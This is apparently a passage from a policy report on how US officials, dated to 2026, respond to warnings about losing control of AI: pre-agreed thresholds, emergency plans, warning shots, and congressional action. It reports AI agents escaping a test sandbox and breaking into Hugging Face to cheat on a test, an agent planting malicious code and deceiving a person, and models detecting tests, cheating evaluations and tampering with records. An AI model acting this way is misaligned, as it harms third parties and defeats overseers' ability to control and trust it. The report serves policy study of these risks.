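People who warn about AI and want to slow it down may also meet suspicion. The House Intelligence Committee cites public reports that China and Russia may be exploiting American arguments over new data centres to weaken the US lead in AI, though it calls the underlying concerns legitimate. Campaigners against AI development may now have to convince committee members that they are not helping a rival country, much as Szilard faced questions about his loyalty.

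### Deciding in advance

If officials struggle to turn belief into a decision, they could make part of the decision in advance. They could agree, for example, that if an independent test shows that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown, a named official must take a specific step within a set number of days. That step might be restricting access to the model, or only briefing the president. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree to such a rule, because sceptics don't expect the finding to occur. A rule agreed in advance also reduces officials' fear of being wrong, since following it is easier to defend than acting on a hunch.

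A serious weakness of thresholds agreed in advance is that the warning sign they rely on may not appear. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable signs would precede human-level AI. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 possible futures end in catastrophe. The sign appears in half of those 50 and in 5 per cent of the other 950.

Chance of catastrophe if the sign appears: 25 ÷ (25 + 47.5) ≈ 34 per cent

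Chance of catastrophe if it does not: 25 ÷ (25 + 902.5) ≈ 2.7 per cent

The sign raises the chance from 5 per cent to 34 per cent, which would justify expensive measures. Its absence lowers the chance only to about 3 per cent, so officials could not relax just because a year passed without it. Israel made this mistake in 1973, when the signs its analysts were waiting for never came. Officials should therefore treat a crossed threshold as one reason to act, but not the only one, and somebody has to revise the list of thresholds as the technology changes. A government can also raise a threshold just as a company is about to cross it, so the list is stronger if changing it requires a public explanation.

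Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions should be off limits, whatever the odds, may be more urgent. Besides the nuclear rule, 70 per cent of respondents would forbid AI from starting military actions that could lead to escalation between states, and 67 per cent would ban autonomous cyber operations. Such limits are easier to state than probabilities, but they mostly govern how the armed forces use AI and would not stop a company from losing control of a model in its own laboratory.

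Someone must also be responsible for noticing that a threshold has been crossed. Unlike coordinating the year 2000 repairs, this job would have no end date. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have the expertise and the secure buildings, but they are also under orders to adopt AI quickly, which would give them a conflict of interest like the NSA's over flaws in commercial software. A White House office would be closer to the president but more vulnerable to a change of president. Whichever office has the job needs authority to demand information from companies, because otherwise it will learn of a crossed threshold only when a company chooses to tell it.

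That is also an argument for independent testing. Of the methods for reducing catastrophic risk that IST listed, respondents rated testing and evaluating models the most effective, with 74 per cent giving it four or five out of five, and international coordination the least. Many commented that the government lacks the staff to check what vendors tell it, and one described the policy community as poorly equipped to separate "promotional hype from technical reality". Government testers would help with both false alarms and missed dangers, since they could contradict companies that exaggerate their models' powers as well as those that play them down. But an agency can run excellent tests and simply file the results if nobody has agreed what to do about a bad one.

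Emergency plans cover cases where prevention fails or no warning comes. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues examined how well the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of AI emergency: a powerful system becomes able to escape human control, a foreign actor steals an advanced model's weights, or users bypass a released model's safeguards and work on a biological weapon. These emergencies call for different responses, and officials with only a general plan for "AI risk" would discover this during the emergency. For example, a government might cut the power to a data centre housing an uncontrolled system, but this would do nothing about weights a foreign power had already copied.

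Of the 42 people who took the survey's section on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. Almost half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. These answers suggest that regaining control would be hard to improvise, so a useful plan would have to start before deployment, with a way to isolate the system and a person who has the legal power to order it. Mauro records that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute suggested at the launch that analysts work out what the government can do under existing executive powers, because Congress is slow. This would be inexpensive and worth doing even if officials think the institute exaggerates the danger.

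In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "America Should Assume the Worst About AI", Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND argued that national security officials should prepare for grave AI crises without waiting for experts to agree on how likely those crises are. This approach suits a divided profession because people who put the chance of losing control of AI at 15 per cent and people who put it at 75 per cent can both justify a plan, and arguing over who is right would delay it.

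Cynthia Grabo's worry that analysts lose credibility by constantly warning of the worst case applies less to planning, because planners can prepare for an event without warning that it is about to happen. A harder problem is that there is more than one worst case. Preparing for China to get far ahead would naturally mean building and adopting AI faster, while preparing for AI systems to escape control would mean going more carefully. The House committee also told the country to "imagine and prepare for the worst", and it concluded that the agencies should speed up. Planners who assume the worst need to write down both cases and look first for steps that help in either, such as protecting model weights from theft, testing systems before the armed forces rely on them and making sure that someone can switch them off.

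## Whether AI incidents work as warnings

Many people who want governments to prepare for losing control of AI expect officials to begin only after something goes wrong. They are counting on a warning shot, a limited incident that people take as evidence of a much larger danger to come. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that an accident might persuade governments where argument has failed, because they find it hard to justify restricting an industry based on a forecast but are used to responding to failures. The post quotes Dario Amodei, who once took a similar view, as saying that much stronger measures might become necessary, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

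The argument has four premises: someone notices the incident, officials take it as evidence of a larger danger, they aim their response at that danger, and the response comes in time. Because all four must hold, the argument is weaker than any one of them. Suppose that the chance of the first is 90 per cent and the chance of each later one, if those before it hold, is 50 per cent. A single incident then works as a warning with a probability of

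0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 11 per cent

If five such incidents were independent, there would be about a 45 per cent chance that at least one worked as a warning. In practice they would not be independent, because the same officials would bring the same doubts to each one, and they might take less notice of the fifth than of the first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. A swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own) escaped the isolated test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to cheat on the test. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known case of its kind and notes that no human directed it. The agents reached a limited amount of internal data and some passwords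 before Hugging Face shut them out. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) describes a separate case that summer, in which an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used false identities to deceive a person into running it.

The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the break-in. OpenAI seems not to have known what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack in public. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, told CNAS's readers that this matters because companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms somebody else, while one that stays inside their own systems can remain hidden. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that there had been several rogue swarms, one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI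 let METR investigate only one of the incidents and gave it six days on site.

Kokotajlo expects such incidents to become harder to notice. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the text it produces while working through a problem, but he thinks this is ending. Models are also becoming better at hacking than people and might tamper with records of their actions. The agents in July had received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

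The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), published five months before the break-in, suggested that loss of control would probably develop gradually rather than in one obvious overnight event. If so, the July incident may have been unusually easy to recognise. House Democrats have since asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. This would discourage a company from keeping a discovery to itself, but in July the 48 hours would have started only at detection, about a week late. CNAS therefore wants companies to report on their monitoring as well as their accidents, so that officials can judge whether a company would notice an accident.

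### What the break-in was evidence of

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot is by definition not a disaster, so anyone who was not already worried can describe it as a fault that engineers have fixed. His example was "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. People found the threats funny and, after seeing enough of them, stopped finding them remarkable. Similarly, many industrial accidents followed small faults that had done no harm and that staff had learned to live with.

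The reaction to the July break-in partly matched what Gwern would predict. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) says "barely anyone treated it as a scandal." But CNAS called it a warning shot within a week of OpenAI's disclosure.

A fair-minded official could have reached a conclusion between these, that the July break-in was good evidence that companies cannot yet reliably control their most capable models, but much weaker evidence that such models will one day be impossible to stop. The break-in established that AI agents can leave their confinement and attack a third party in pursuit of a task, without their makers noticing. It also fit a wider pattern. CNAS reports that at least one in six of the frontier models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, and that every frontier model tested by Britain's AI Security Institute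 cheated or tried to. But the agents in July seem to have been after a better test result, not power, and Hugging Face contained them.

How far this should move an official depends a great deal on where he started. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which sceptics considered a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Even this would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. They were treating the incidents as about 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. An official who gave the same evidence the same weight, but had started at 5 per cent, would reach

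(0.05 × 2.5) ÷ (0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95) ≈ 12 per cent

In the earlier threshold example, 12 per cent is enough to justify the measure that costs 50 units. The sceptics' 0.25 per cent is just enough to justify the measure that costs 1 unit, which they would have rejected before. The two groups could agree completely about what the incidents mean and still want very different responses. The July break-in killed nobody, so it should change either group's estimate by less than this.

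In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that people will experience a disaster as a warning only if somebody has already taught them what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, relatives suspect murder, and most of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. The cause of the July incident became clear sooner, because OpenAI itself named it within days of Hugging Face's account. The argument then quickly moved from what had happened to what it meant, and her point holds for that second question.

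One of her readers replied that accidents are useful mainly to engineers. Investigators study every air crash to learn how to prevent the next one, and nobody needs to be frightened into wanting safe aircraft. On this view, what happened in July could do a lot of good without persuading any politicians. The comparison is limited, though, because air crash investigators have a legal right to the wreckage, whereas METR had six days to investigate.

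### The people who raised the alarm

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, but Congress showed little urgency until the second week of September. By then, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter, deliberately recalling Einstein's, that called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until that week, many lawmakers had been concerned about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. Coxon's resignation prompted Democrats and some Republicans to propose investigations.

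Seven weeks passed between the disclosure and the resignation, which suggests that politicians would not respond to the incident until people had interpreted it for them. Congress was in summer recess for part of that time, which may explain some of the delay. Coxon's post might also have had no effect if the break-in had not made it believable.

Amodei's warning included a mechanism, a rough date and an estimate of the damage, which is much more than officials usually get. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and keep control of them, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying "the entire internet".) But this is a forecast by one person, who runs an AI company, and his essay gave officials no independent way to check the date.

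On 30 September, Kokotajlo asked the Senate for much more openness about what happens inside AI companies, and for the companies to use less of their computing power to automate AI research. He puts the chance that they will fully automate that research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for research and development, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share. This proposal is simple and, with access to the companies' records, fairly easy to check. But the delay would be limited. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, 10 per cent of it would match the amount originally used for research after log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 years.

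President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" in his posts. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that he worried about losing to China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the cybersecurity industry had stirred up the fear.

Not everyone in the administration agreed. Michael Garcia, who had worked on policy at the government's cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He had seen technology executives call Trump to complain about a possible new policy, which officials then changed or dropped. Some officials had accepted that the incident pointed to something larger, but they did not have the authority to decide what to do. This helps to explain how a government can fail to act on the danger even when many people in it take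 the danger seriously, as the survey of national security professionals found.

### What governments did

Officials had come closer to restricting AI in the spring, before any models escaped. In May 2026, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that attackers would use AI to exploit software weaknesses much faster. The White House then considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, compared the idea to how regulators review medicines.

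The result was much milder. Jen Easterly (2026) writes in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* that Trump abandoned an order on reviewing new models hours before he was due to sign it, then signed a similar one with a shorter review. Companies can decline to take part, and the order exempts open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A White House official said that the agencies had finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August, but Rep. Lieu's office complains in *AI models are escaping their cages* that nobody had published it.

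The main responses after July came in the autumn. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, agreeing to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left room for later regulation but that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

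On 4 October, a few days after ordering agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force, which has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its first task is to keep the United States in the lead, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." But the Force will also make the kind of modest preparation that a warning shot ought to produce. It will examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

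The Justice Department then set up its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum is about foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. Prosecutors look for people to prosecute, but there was nobody to prosecute in July.

Washington and Beijing also began to talk about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported their first AI dialogue in the same month that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The two governments agreed to continue it as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before a November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and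 set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

The table grades each response by the five degrees used earlier: attention, study, organisation, money and restriction.

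| Response | Highest degree reached by December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new models before release | Organisation | Companies may refuse |
| White House accord | Attention; companies promise some organisation of their own | No legal force |
| Super Intelligence Force | Organisation | Its report comes in February 2027 |
| Justice Department task force | Organisation | Concerned with misuse |
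| US–China dialogue | Attention, or organisation once the incident channel works | The promise on military AI is unwritten |
| AI safety bills in Congress | Attention | None has become law |
| Limits on chip exports | Restriction | Directed at China |

The only restriction in the table was a response to a foreign rival. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted American chips through data centres abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support from the leaders of both parties in the House for adding further limits to the year-end defence bill. This was driven by a scandal over Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage, not by the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

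An alarming event can also make governments pursue a dangerous technology faster. *Warning shots*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet bombs and missiles, but the satellite shocked them into racing the Soviet Union. Congress spent heavily on science education, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. An American official who sees the events of July mainly as proof of how powerful AI has become could easily decide to race too.

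Two nuclear accidents suggest that international agreement after a disaster also depends on harm crossing borders and on a suitable institution already existing. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules for American reactors but no treaty, since the harm stayed in Pennsylvania. After Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe in 1986, governments agreed two treaties within five months, one on warning each other and one on giving help. They could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it. No comparable body exists for AI. The channel that Washington and Beijing are planning would do roughly what the Chernobyl treaty on early warning does, though for only two countries, and they began work on it before an AI accident had crossed a border.

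Britain and the European Union had more in place when the break-in happened. Britain's AI Security Institute has about $88 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million. Three American think tanks have recommended between $59 million and $100 million for the American centre. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Because all of these arrangements predate the break-in, they are better evidence for preparing early than for the power of warning shots.

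### The case against hurrying

Officials who resisted stronger measures made three arguments, and the strongest was about China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". A country that slows down alone gives up an advantage and may not make the world much safer, because its rival can still build the dangerous system.

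This is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Whether AI fits that description depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In an invented example, a country that races while its rival slows down gains 10 units and the rival loses 10. The chance of a catastrophe striking both countries is 10 per cent if both race, 6 per cent if only one does and 1 per cent if neither does. The table shows what one country can expect from each choice.

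| Loss to each country in a catastrophe | If the rival slows down | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | Race +4, slow −1 | Race −10, slow −16 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 220 units | Race −3.2, slow −2.2 | Race −22, slow −23.2 | Do what the rival does |
| 300 units | Race −8, slow −3 | Race −30, slow −28 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

Only the top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax will see only that row, and will race. In the middle row, each country would slow down if it could be sure the other would too, so the most valuable thing either can have is a way to check. In the bottom row, a country should slow down even if the other doesn't. *Warning shots*, a GreaterWrong post with a similar title to the one about Sputnik, predicts that politicians will act without waiting for a disaster once they understand that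 AI might kill them too, as they did over nuclear weapons. They would then have moved to one of the lower rows. The figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the China argument depends on first deciding how serious the danger is, so it can't be used to settle that question.

China's spy chief warned in September that AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, which suggests that Beijing has its own reasons for caution. But the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" in the American debate. Trump says that the United States leads "by a pretty good period", and a longer lead would make a short delay less risky. By May, his administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted sales of one of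 the main types. A government that feared losing the race had reason to withhold chips first, because that would slow China without slowing any American developer.

David Sacks argued to Amodei and Altman that companies can restrain themselves, and the accord rests on the same argument. In its favour, companies can act sooner than Congress and know better where to stop. But the evidence from the autumn is not encouraging. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, by 26 November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon. OpenAI did publish figures on how fast its models' basic training was improving, asked competitors to do the same, and proposed using the figures to pace development. Such figures would at least let outsiders see whether anyone was slowing down. Kokotajlo told the senators to look for this too, because the companies' progress towards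 automating research would visibly slow if they meant what they said.

Johnson also objected that lawmakers should not panic, and he had some grounds for this. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* notes that when Congress returned on 14 September, the House had only four working days before members left to campaign. A law written in four days about a technology that few members understand would probably have been bad, and the surveillance powers that followed the attacks of 2001 show how long a hasty response can last.

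But several of the bills predated the panic. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a 269-page draft on 4 June. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents on 25 June, before the break-in. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven parts of the June draft had passed a House committee in July and that none had reached the floor. The part about catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would make companies publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and let independent bodies check their work. It went to a different committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By December, nobody could fairly call these emergency laws. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, co-sponsored a bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which he thought was the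 least anyone could ask. He told CNN that if people cannot turn off a rogue system, they may as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse".

### The comparison with 2001

The fullest reply to the case for waiting came from a former security official. The Oman Observer printed *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* on 25 August without a byline, but the writer mentions a career in counterterrorism and having led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025. Jen Easterly led CISA in those years, and she had written about Trump's order in The New York Times in June.

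Easterly compares the summer of 2026 with the summer of 2001, when the system was "blinking red", in the words of CIA director George Tenet. She argues that the separate signs were visible then but nobody put them together. She finds the same pattern before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the financial crisis of 2008 and the meltdown at Fukushima. In her view, the AI incidents have been easy to dismiss because none did serious harm.

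The comparison is imperfect because the AI incidents do not point to any one coming event. In 2001 the FBI held evidence about particular people at particular flight schools, and quicker work might have uncovered the plot. Easterly also chose only warnings that came true, as Clarke and Eddy did, though she concedes that not every warning deserves drastic action.

Her proposal still does not depend on the comparison. She wants the government to convene a weekly AI risks council, where technical leaders from the companies and senior intelligence officials would review incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Their assessment would go to a single White House official, who could order tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. CISA ran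 something similar for cyberattacks, and she says fierce competitors cooperated.

A group that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week will raise false alarms, and the companies would be helping to judge their own accidents. But the assessments would include the evidence against each explanation, and most of what the official could order is inexpensive. The council would need no new law or agency, so Johnson's objection to emergency legislation does not apply. The council differs from the Super Intelligence Force mainly in having one person who must decide and in working weekly, while the Force will deliver one report after four months.

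Another lesson from 2001 supports doing more. Sanger and Volz recall Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", which held that the government had to act on even a remote chance of nuclear terrorism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the risk of mass extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. However, the doctrine was part of the thinking that led to the invasion of Iraq, and a 1 per cent chance justifies holding a weekly meeting far more easily than it justifies going to war.

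### Whether the response will come in time

In the elections of 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. A slightly more direct AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

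Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee under the new majority, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and says AI should count as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus whose work will include looking into the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advising Congress on them.

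The Democrats won the elections but still lack the power to pass these laws. They have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto what passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings early in 2027 but says many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws of their own, and may lose Obernolte's support as a result. The Democrats also disagree with one another. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction, Lau and colleagues report. On 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain.

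Whether this is too slow depends on whose forecast is right. Amodei's 6 to 12 months would end between March and September 2027. The Force will have reported by then, but the new Congress will have sat for only two to eight months. If Kokotajlo is right that research has an even chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028, there is time to pass a law, but not much time to correct a bad one. Sceptics would say that both forecasts are too early, and that Congress can take as long as it did to regulate aviation or medicines. An official who is unsure whom to believe has reason to start with measures that are quick to adopt and easy to reverse.

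None of the responses since July is known to have raised the budget of the American testing centre, which would have to check whether the next incident was a bug or something worse. Raising that budget to the highest figure the think tanks suggest would take another $90 million. By comparison, CNAS cites projections that leading American companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year. Congress could put the extra money in one of the spending bills that it has to pass anyway and that presidents seldom veto.
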